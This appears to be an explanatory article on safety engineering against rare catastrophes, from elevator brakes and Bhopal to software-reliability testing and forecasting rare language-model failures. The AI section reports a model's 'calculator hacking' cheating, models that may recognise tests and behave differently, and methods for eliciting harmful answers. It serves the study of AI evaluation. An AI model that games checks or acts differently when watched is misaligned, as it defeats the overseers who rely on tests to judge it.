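# Safe design and organisational factors as defences against rare catastrophic failures

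## What does it mean to defend against rare catastrophes by design?

Safety engineering is the study of how machines, industrial plants and the organisations that run them cause harm, and of how to make that harm rarer or less severe. Much of it starts from a known danger. An engineer works out how a part might fail and adds something to stop it failing that way. This method suits rare catastrophes poorly, because they often result from a sequence of events that nobody wrote down in advance. Engineers therefore also build in features that limit the harm whatever sets it off, as elevator brakes have long done, and try to run the organisation so that many kinds of accident become less likely.

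At the New York world's fair in 1854, Elisha Otis demonstrated a hoist whose platform would stop rather than fall if its rope snapped. Scientific American's *Hold the Elevator* (2013) describes the mechanism, drawing on the magazine's 1854 account. The lifting rope pulled on a vertical rod, the rod pulled on a pair of levers, and the levers held two pawls (hinged catches) clear of the toothed racks on either side of the platform. If the pull stopped, the pawls caught in the racks and held the platform up, whether the rope had broken, worked loose from the driving shaft or lost its connection to the engine. Otis's patent *Improvement in hoisting apparatus* (1861) describes springs that push the pawls into the racks and hooked teeth that let the weight of the load lock them there.

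Otis's brake responds only to a slack rope, so he didn't need to list everything that could slacken it, whether wear, a bad splice, a fire, a saboteur with a knife or some cause he never imagined. He was probably not the first to see this. According to Elevator World's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2*, George Prior had designed a similar catch for mine hoists in 1807. Modern elevators use excess speed as the trigger instead. As the Otis company's *High-Rise Safety Systems* explains, a governor tracks the car's speed and, if the car goes too fast, engages brakes that clamp onto the rails. MSHA, the US mine safety agency, puts the threshold at 15 to 25% above the rated speed. Excess speed is an even broader trigger than a slack rope, because it also covers faults that leave the rope whole.

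### The principle and its terms

The general argument for such devices is that nobody can foresee every catastrophe in detail, or build a specific defence against one that nobody has foreseen. The remaining defences are features and conditions that help against many causes at once.

A hazard is a source of danger, or a state of the system, that can lead to harm, such as a leaking valve or a loaded platform hanging over a shaft. A tail event has a very low probability and a very large impact. The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a graph that plots how often events of each size occur. A black swan is a tail event that most people did not foresee. A great earthquake in California would be a tail event but not a black swan, because people there expect one sooner or later.

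A safe design principle is a general feature that designers build into a system to prevent or limit harm. The elevator brake is a fail-safe, meaning a feature that puts the system in a harmless state when a part fails. A systemic factor is a condition of the organisation or its surroundings that changes the chance of many kinds of accident at once. Examples include competitive pressure, regulation and how seriously the staff take safety. In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks illustrates systemic factors with a crowded event where guests keep spilling their drinks. The organiser can ask the people who spilled drinks last time to be more careful, or can hire a bigger room, which reduces spills without anyone having to predict who will bump into whom.

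The argument's opening claim is weaker than it looks, because "most people did not foresee" leaves room for some who did. Hendrycks counts both the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as black swans, although a minority of financial experts predicted the first and epidemiologists had warned governments for years about a pandemic. In such cases, one remedy is to listen to the minority. Organisations can also look for surprises, for instance by hiring a "red team" to attack their own system. But a government or company receives many warnings, most of them about things that never happen, and even a thorough search misses something. So organisations should have general defences as well as specific ones. The engineer Nancy Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes her field's aim as "to prevent foreseeable accidents and to minimize the result of unforeseen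 ones".

A general defence covers many causes of some class of harm, but someone still has to identify that class. Otis could ignore the causes of a fall, but he had to foresee the fall itself and how strong a brake would be needed to stop it. His pawls don't protect against a fire in the car or a door that opens onto an empty shaft.

A defence also has to work when the thing it guards against has happened. On 3 September 2025 a car of the Glória funicular in Lisbon ran away downhill and hit a building, killing 16 people. *Fatal Lisbon funicular crash linked to faulty cable and maintenance failures* (Pires and Fisayo-Bambi, 2025) summarises the preliminary official report. The cable that joined the two cars and balanced their weight broke. Safety systems then cut the power, which disabled the pneumatic brake, and the manual brake was too weak to stop the car. The investigators had written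 in an earlier note, quoted in LaPresse's *Lisbon tragedy funicular accident caused by cable break between cabins* (2025), that the brakes could not stop moving cars unless the cable was balancing them.

In an elevator of the kind Otis describes, springs apply the machine brake and electricity holds it off, so a power cut stops the car. In the Lisbon funicular crash, the power cut instead disabled a brake. A routine inspection that morning had found nothing unusual about the cable, according to CTV News' *Crashed Lisbon funicular had faulty cable*, so better brakes would have been needed to prevent the crash. This account may still change, as the new target for the final report is the end of March 2027, according to Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026).

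### Putting risk into an equation

The classic measure of risk takes each hazard, multiplies the probability of an accident by the harm it would do, and adds up the results:

Risk = Σ P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

Suppose a plant has a one-in-ten chance each year of a small leak that costs $10,000, and a one-in-100,000 chance of an explosion that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $1,000 a year from the leak and $10,000 a year from the explosion, so most of the risk comes from an event that no one at the plant is likely to see in their career.

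However, the sum includes only hazards that somebody has listed, so it leaves out black swans, no matter how much they add to the real risk. Even for the rare events on the list, the probabilities are based on very little data.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use a version that divides risk up differently:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and common the danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact, so the formula is more useful for thinking about the factors than for calculating risk. For example, to limit the risk from a leak, the owners of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals to reduce the hazard, build far from any town to reduce exposure, or give the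 workers protective clothing to reduce vulnerability.

Designers can often reduce exposure in particular before anyone knows what the accident will be. Using a milder chemical requires knowing which chemical is the problem, but a remote site protects the town from a leak, an explosion, a fire or the release of some compound that nobody knew the plant could produce.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the product by the "ability to cope", meaning the capacity to recover afterwards. If recovery is impossible, the divisor is zero and the risk has no upper limit. They use this to distinguish existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The formula classifies these risks more than it measures them, since it gives each one an infinite value and so cannot rank them.

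### Reliability and safety

Engineers often express reliability in "nines". If p is the probability that a system works correctly on a given occasion, then its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 99.9% of the time fails about once in a thousand uses. Here p is 0.999, so 1 − p is 0.001, its base-ten logarithm is −3, and k is 3. A system with a fourth nine, 99.99%, fails about once in ten thousand uses. The scale is useful because 99.9% and 99.99% look almost the same, although the failure rates differ tenfold.

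Nines measure how often something fails, not how much harm the failure does. A chess program and a self-driving car may both have three nines, but only the car can kill someone when it fails. A change that adds nines can also add danger. In Leveson's example, the makers of a pressure tank raise its bursting pressure relative to its normal working pressure, for instance by thickening the walls. The tank then ruptures less often, but the change often introduces new dangers of an explosion or a chemical reaction if it does rupture. The explosion danger arises because a tank that bursts at a higher pressure releases more stored energy. If ruptures became ten times rarer but twenty times as destructive, the tank would gain one nine of reliability while its risk doubled.

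An accident can also happen without any failure. Leveson describes a computer-controlled batch chemical reactor in England. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added to the reactor and the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise, so the flow stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents went into the atmosphere.

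Every component had done what its specification required, so a reliability analysis, which looks for parts that break, would have found nothing. Leveson's remedy is to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The seemingly sensible general defence of "freeze everything" assumes that standing still is safe, which was false for a reactor that had just received its catalyst.

### Preventing accidents and limiting their harm

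Preventive measures lower the probability of an accident, while protective measures lower the harm once one has begun. Hendrycks illustrates the difference with the Titanic, which had watertight compartments to keep it from sinking and lifeboats to save the people on board if it sank anyway. There were too few lifeboats, partly because the planners expected them to ferry people to a rescue ship, which would not require a seat for everyone at once.

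Whether a device is preventive or protective depends on which event counts as the accident. Otis's brake is protective if the accident is the rope breaking, but preventive if the accident is the platform hitting the ground. Analysts therefore have to define the event before they can classify the safety measures.

Hendrycks's general advice is to put more weight on prevention, since it usually costs less to avoid an accident than to clean up after one. That is sound for accidents somebody has thought of, but it needs adjusting for the others. A device that blocks a particular cause is useful only if the designer has identified that cause, whereas a device that limits harm can work even when the cause is unknown. A system also usually has far fewer ways to hurt people than ways to go wrong. Systemic factors are the main exception, because they can prevent accidents whose causes nobody has identified.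 A company under less pressure to ship, or with a regulator that checks its work, will probably make fewer mistakes of every sort, including unforeseen ones. The two defences therefore belong together, because design features mostly contain accidents and organisational conditions mostly make them less likely to start.

### Where the idea comes from

Military engineers took up this way of thinking in the 1950s because learning from accidents had become too expensive. The older method, "fly–fix–fly", was to investigate a crash, remove its cause and carry on. By Leveson's account, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and most of the blame fell on pilots. The new intercontinental missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be explained that way. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational.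 Waiting for a first accident was also unacceptable with nuclear weapons. In 1962 the Air Force published its first specification for "system safety", the discipline of looking for hazards in the whole system, including its people, before it goes into use. Commercial aviation kept fly–fix–fly and did well with it. Leveson attributes this partly to aircraft designs that change slowly.

Three writers, none of them writing mainly about AI, then supplied most of the theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems the parts interact in so many ways, and trouble spreads so fast, that accidents are bound to happen however good the management. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, from the machinery up to the regulator. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, argued in *The Black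 Swan* (2007) that past data are a poor guide to extreme events, and that it is wiser to limit the damage from surprises than to try to forecast them.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika brought safe design and organisational factors together for AI researchers. They set out seven safe design principles, including fail-safes and least privilege (giving each person or component only the access its task requires). They also listed systemic factors, including safety culture, the cost of safety features, competition and regulation. They concluded that researchers need not show that their work blocks a particular failure, because work that improves a diffuse condition such as safety culture also counts. However, the benefit of this indirect work is harder to check.

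The 2022 paper says the concepts it borrows have let dozens of industries run high-risk systems "without catastrophes", which is too strong for a group that includes nuclear power and chemicals. Hendrycks's 2024 textbook makes more cautious claims. It recommends safe design principles as "a good first step" but warns against adding too much complexity, and it says work on systemic factors can reduce the risk of both foreseeable accidents and black swans. It also cautions that comparing AI with rockets or power plants can mislead, and that a safety method that works for one technology may fail when engineers copy it directly onto another.

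## Why are testing and risk estimates not enough?

General defences matter partly because engineers can't measure every rare risk and deal with the large ones. Engineers usually measure a risk by running the system many times and counting the failures, or by calculating it from what they know about the system's parts and surroundings. Both methods work well for common failures but poorly for failures that happen once in a million or a billion uses. Those rare failures matter a great deal when a single one can kill hundreds of people.

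### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p each time it runs, and no run affects another. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who has seen n clean runs wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

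p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence only that the machine fails in less than 1% of runs. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, also without a failure.

The rule applies to hours as well as runs. Some safety-critical equipment on civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

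The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that nobody alters the machine during testing. If the machine fails and an engineer repairs it, the earlier hours without failure become much weaker evidence of its reliability, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

### Why nobody can certify critical software by testing alone

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes, and nobody knows how many remain. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy of such a program would run, on average, for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still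 take 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

Extrapolating from the bugs that programmers have already found does not avoid the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows down. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

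Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This relies on the versions seldom making the same mistake, which testing cannot confirm either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the failures were independent.

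Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem through the tester's beliefs. If someone starts with no idea how reliable a program is and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. A tester can expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test only if they more or less expected them before the test.

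A company's good record gives such a belief only a little support. If its method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next project will miss its target. Combining a good record with a long test without failures helps, but according to Littlewood and Strigini the combined evidence still falls far short of what is needed.

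These results do not cover all software. Butler and Finelli's figures depend on how often the system has to respond, and a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

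Computers have also become much faster and cheaper, which makes very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but still think their basic message holds. Even when enough tests can be run, it remains uncertain whether the simulator behaves like the real plant and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They add that they never proposed a single numerical limit for all software, although other writers often attribute one to them.

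### Why averages mislead

Even a good estimate of the average damage can be a poor guide if rare events cause most of the damage. Statisticians call quantities dominated by rare, extreme values heavy-tailed. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks compares height with wealth. Adding one person to a sample of a few hundred hardly changes the average height, however tall that person is, but adding one billionaire can multiply the average wealth many times over. The average of a heavy-tailed quantity eventually stabilises, but only with far more data than people usually have.

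His example of a lottery shows what this does to decisions. A player wins $15 in 99.9% of plays and loses $10,000 in the other 0.1%. The expected result of each play is

0.999 × $15 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $4.985

so the lottery looks worth playing. If the chance of losing is actually 0.3%, the expected result becomes

0.997 × $15 − 0.003 × $10,000 = −$15.045

and the player should stay away. A change of a fifth of a percentage point has turned a good bet into a bad one.

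The two lotteries are hard to tell apart by playing. Someone who has won all 1,000 of their plays has collected $15,000 and probably feels confident. But the rule of three puts the upper limit on their chance of losing each play at 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which only just rules out the losing lottery. A shorter winning streak wouldn't rule it out.

Hendrycks concludes that waiting for more data is often a mistake when the harm is heavy-tailed. Most new observations will come from ordinary days, and the one that settles the question may be the catastrophe itself. This is a good reason to take cheap precautions early, but a weaker reason to take expensive ones. Someone still has to compare their cost with a risk that nobody can measure well, and a vague fear of the worst case could justify almost any spending.

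### When the estimate itself is wrong

Theory may be able to establish very small probabilities that testing cannot. Physicists relied on the laws of physics, rather than repeated trials, to argue that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said at a conference that the odds of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) causing a black-hole disaster were below 10⁻⁴⁰.

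Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, object that such a number is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that people actually care about is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe will happen. The possibility that the report is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the reader's estimate of the risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

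One chance in a thousand is not an overly pessimistic guess for the rate of serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts make mistakes even when they know that the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, starts by observing that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough "are so often wrong".

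The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State relied on an analysis that put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected limit was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the flaw hadn't hidden a danger.

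The formula's weakness is that its result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have little idea what value to give it. If the reader in the example had chosen one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been only two in a billion. The formula is better at showing that a tiny estimate deserves little trust than at supplying a replacement. Critics have complained that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

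One recommendation is to use several independent arguments, so that a flaw in one doesn't undermine the others. For example, physicists who examined the risk of black holes at the LHC argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge. If both arguments were wrong, similar black holes made by cosmic rays inside dense stars would long ago have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

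### What risk assessment does well

The nuclear industry has the best case for trying to calculate rare risks. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated the risk of a serious accident at American reactors. There had been too few meltdowns to estimate the risk from past accidents, so the team drew branching diagrams. Each began with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and split at every point where a safety system might work or fail. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, and the team combined those rates to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, became standard in the industry.

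The study also found risks that designers had missed. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipes, but the team concluded that small leaks, ordinary disturbances such as a loss of outside power, and human error contributed more to the risk. The team also drew attention to a pair of one-way valves between the reactor's high-pressure circuit and some low-pressure pipes. If both valves failed, cooling water would escape outside the containment building, where the emergency pumps could not recover it. In 1979 the accident at Three Mile Island began with an ordinary disturbance, became a small leak through a stuck valve, and grew worse because the operators misread what was happening.

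The study's estimate of total risk was less convincing than its details. In 1978, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, but the panel supported wider use of the method. That verdict seems right, because a comparison between two weaknesses in the same plant can still be correct when errors affect both, while the estimate of total risk is affected by every error and every accident left out of the diagrams.

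The method is also weaker for software than for pumps. Littlewood and Strigini note that analysts often derive their model of a system from its design, so they can repeat the designer's mistakes. Regulators have nevertheless set stricter targets. The protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and for a later British reactor proposal the limit was once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching progress in anyone's ability to show that a system met its target.

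### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

Users send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure that occurs once in a billion queries could happen daily. Language models still seem easier to test than aircraft, because they answer separate queries and a computer can send them millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such rare failures from tests with far fewer queries than users send.

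They began by estimating each test query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it will produce the bad behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 will probably pass a single test, but the request's elicitation probability is 0.001. This shows how close the model is to failing even when no test has failed. The researchers then took the ten highest probabilities in the test set and converted each probability p into a score:

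ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect the highest score among n queries to rise linearly with log n. The researchers fitted a line to the ten points and extended it. They could use the riskiest query in 1,000, for example, to forecast the score of the riskiest in 100,000.

Forecasts for the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time for misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still act on a forecast that a failure will probably appear in the first week of use.

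The forecasts rest on the strong assumptions that queries in real use resemble those in the test and that users don't change their tactics after seeing how the model responds. Attackers do change their tactics this way. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, well short of billions of queries. In most of the misuse experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword because judging whole answers would have taken far more resources.

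Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, addressed that last problem. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more readily, collected those answers and then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, they gave that answer a weight of one-thousandth. They could then estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, a tenth to a twentieth of the number needed when repeatedly sampling the original model.

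They also showed that asking a model a question only once can miss harmful answers. The open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when the researchers asked each one once. When they asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocent rewording could also raise the risk. For one question to another model, Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% when the researchers used the paraphrase, out of 25, most likely to produce one. The method requires access to the model's internals and relies on a second AI model to recognise harmful answers.

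Outsiders usually have no such access. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only a model's replies. They split a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, estimate the probability of each step given the one before, and multiply these probabilities. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

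OpenAI has compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply and counted the bad replies. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the eventual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did help where rates changed substantially. The team set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. At a billion replies a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold would happen almost 30,000 times a day.

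All these methods help testing find more failures, but a person or program must still recognise the bad behaviour, so they work best for failures that people have already described. An AI model may also realise that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that models were much less likely to suspect a test when it replayed real conversations than in conventional evaluations. But if a model can still tell the difference, even a billion clean tests may be poor evidence of how it behaves in use.

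### What has to supplement testing

Engineers who need very high confidence in a system have traditionally combined testing with a thorough understanding of how it works. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), they need a nearly complete account of how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces each one, and how they know that the builders carried all this out correctly. Engineers set out the evidence and reasoning in an "assurance case", a structured argument that others can examine and challenge. An assurance case can also be wrong, as Ord and colleagues' formula implies, but critics can check its steps one by one, which they cannot do with a bare failure count.

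Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand the AI part of a system in the detail that an assurance case needs, because developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on examples and its inner workings remain opaque. They regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the model and surround it with simpler safeguards that engineers can understand and check.

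## Which design principles limit damage when the cause is unforeseen?

Engineers have long put simple safeguards around machinery that they could not fully predict, and they tend to apply them in a particular order. The standard order, given in *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), is to try to eliminate the hazard, then make it less likely to arise, then control it if it does, and finally limit the damage. Inherently safer design comes first because it removes or reduces the hazard, and the other principles deal with the danger that can't be removed.

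### Inherently safer design

In 1974 a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, led to an explosion that killed 28 people. According to Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy*, the leak was large because the process converted only 6% of the hydrocarbon fed into it, and the other 94% had to be recycled. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, gave a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak", in which he asked why plants kept so much dangerous material.

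Engineers now group the alternatives into four strategies. They can minimise the amount of dangerous material, substitute a safer one, moderate the conditions (for instance by diluting or cooling it), or simplify the plant so that less can go wrong. Nitroglycerine manufacturers minimised the amount of explosive by replacing a large batch reactor with a small continuous one. By Leveson's account, this cut the time the explosive spent in the reactor from two hours to two minutes. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz gives the example of substituting carbon dioxide for sulphuric acid to control the acidity of drinking water. Waterworks that do this can't overdose the water, because the excess gas doesn't dissolve.

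The pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, stored a large quantity of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid it made as an intermediate step. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank and reacted with the MIC, which heated up. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes four systems that should have helped. The plant had moved the tank's refrigeration elsewhere, the scrubber that should have neutralised the gas was not running, and the flare tower that should have burned it was out of service. The water curtain was corroded and too small for such a release. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped. Reports put the immediate deaths at close to 3,800, and estimates of the number of people seriously harmed run as high as 200,000.

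All four systems existed to control the methyl isocyanate (MIC). Kletz objected that the plant had no need to store MIC, since it could have used the chemical as soon as it was made. The worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. A plant in Texas uses its MIC moments after producing it.

Alarms, valves and training can make the worst accident less likely, but keeping a smaller stock of hazardous material also limits how bad it can be. That limit holds whether the accident starts with water entering a tank, sabotage or something nobody has considered.

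However, reducing one hazard can increase another. The National Research Council studied Bhopal's sister plant in West Virginia, where an explosion in 2008 killed two workers and threw debris against the shield around an MIC tank. Making MIC only as needed would have removed the danger of a catastrophic release, but it would have required a major redesign and given a less pure product. Bayer, the plant's owner, instead chose a process that kept more MIC on site but produced much less wastewater. Smaller stocks can also require more deliveries, which move some of the risk to towns along the route whose emergency services are less prepared.

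Such changes are easiest to make before construction. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to drop a 2024 requirement that existing plants look for safer alternatives, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). Companies can be reluctant to adopt even a cheaper and safer design. Kletz describes a compact rotating machine that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Few companies bought it, because distillation was a small part of a project's budget and managers feared that an unfamiliar machine would delay the rest of the project.

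### Safety margins

A bridge has to carry weight, so its designer can't remove the load. The designer can make the bridge stronger than it should ever need to be. The factor of safety measures how much stronger:

factor of safety = load that would break the part ÷ largest expected load

An engineer estimates the largest load a part will bear, multiplies it by a safety factor and designs the part to hold the result. Suppose the factor is 1.5, but the real load is 20% heavier than expected and the metal 10% weaker. The part still holds, because 1.5 × 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 1.125, which is more than 1. It holds regardless of why the load was heavier or the metal weaker. Gutfraind and Bier (2025) point out in *From nuclear safety to LLM security* that with robust designs, engineers don't have to determine in advance exactly how people will use a system.

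John Roebling planned the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be six times as strong as necessary. In 1878, with the cables partly built, his son Washington discovered that the wire supplier had been passing off rejected wire as good. Nobody could remove the bad wire already in place, but Washington calculated that the cables would still be about five times as strong as necessary, and he had the contractor add some good wire. The original safety margin was large enough to cover a fraud that John had never considered.

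Margins require extra material, which makes aircraft heavier. Aviation rules generally require a safety factor of only 1.5 for an aircraft's structure, so manufacturers rely more on testing and inspection. A margin also protects only against the kind of load the engineer applied it to. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could withstand the steady push of winds far stronger than 40 miles an hour, but a wind of about that speed destroyed it in November 1940. The wind made the deck twist, and the twisting drew more and more energy from the wind until the deck tore apart.

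### Fail-safes

George Westinghouse's first railway air brake, of 1869, sent compressed air along a pipe from the locomotive to push the brakes on. If a hose burst, the train lost its brakes. In his automatic brake of 1872, a drop in pressure puts the brakes on instead. The locomotive keeps the pipe full of compressed air, and every car has its own air tank and a valve that lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder when the pressure in the pipe drops. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose or a broken coupling also lets air out, so if the train breaks in two, both halves stop.

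Leveson classes air brakes as passive safeguards, which rely on physical principles and fail into a safe state. Active safeguards, such as sprinklers, must detect a danger and respond to it, which gives them more ways to fail. A nuclear reactor can use either kind to remove the heat it still produces after shutdown, usually about 6% of its full output. Many water-cooled reactors need pumps for this, but Kletz describes layouts in which hot water rises and cool water sinks fast enough to carry away 25% without a pump. Passive safeguards restrict the design more, and they can still fail. Kletz gives the example of a worker who removes fire insulation for maintenance and forgets to put it back.

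A fail-safe also covers only some failures. In July 2013 a driver parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, relying partly on locomotive brakes that needed a running engine to maintain their air pressure. Firefighters later shut the engine down while putting out a fire on it, and the air leaked away. The handbrakes could not hold the train on their own, and it ran away, killing 47 people. Losing power should have increased the braking force, but it reduced it, as in the Lisbon funicular crash.

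Unlike a train, an aircraft in flight cannot stop safely. Its designers have to keep it flying, with backup systems and practised procedures, and try to make the parts it can do without fail first. If an engine loses several fan blades, the shaking could destroy the wing. Leveson explains that engineers design the engine's mounting to break first, so that the engine falls off and the wing survives. On the early Apollo missions, planners chose a path around the Moon that would bring the spacecraft back to Earth if its engine failed to put it into lunar orbit. Where a system has no such way back to safety, the equipment that detects danger has to be extremely reliable. Engineers may then add equipment to test it, which adds complexity and new ways to fail.

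The safe state can also depend on what a system is for. After two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many websites, reviewed what its products should do when they receive settings they can't read. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the products now keep using the last settings that worked, where possible. Otherwise, each product either "fails open", letting traffic through with reduced checks, or "fails closed", blocking it, depending on which would do less harm.

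### Least privilege and separation of duties

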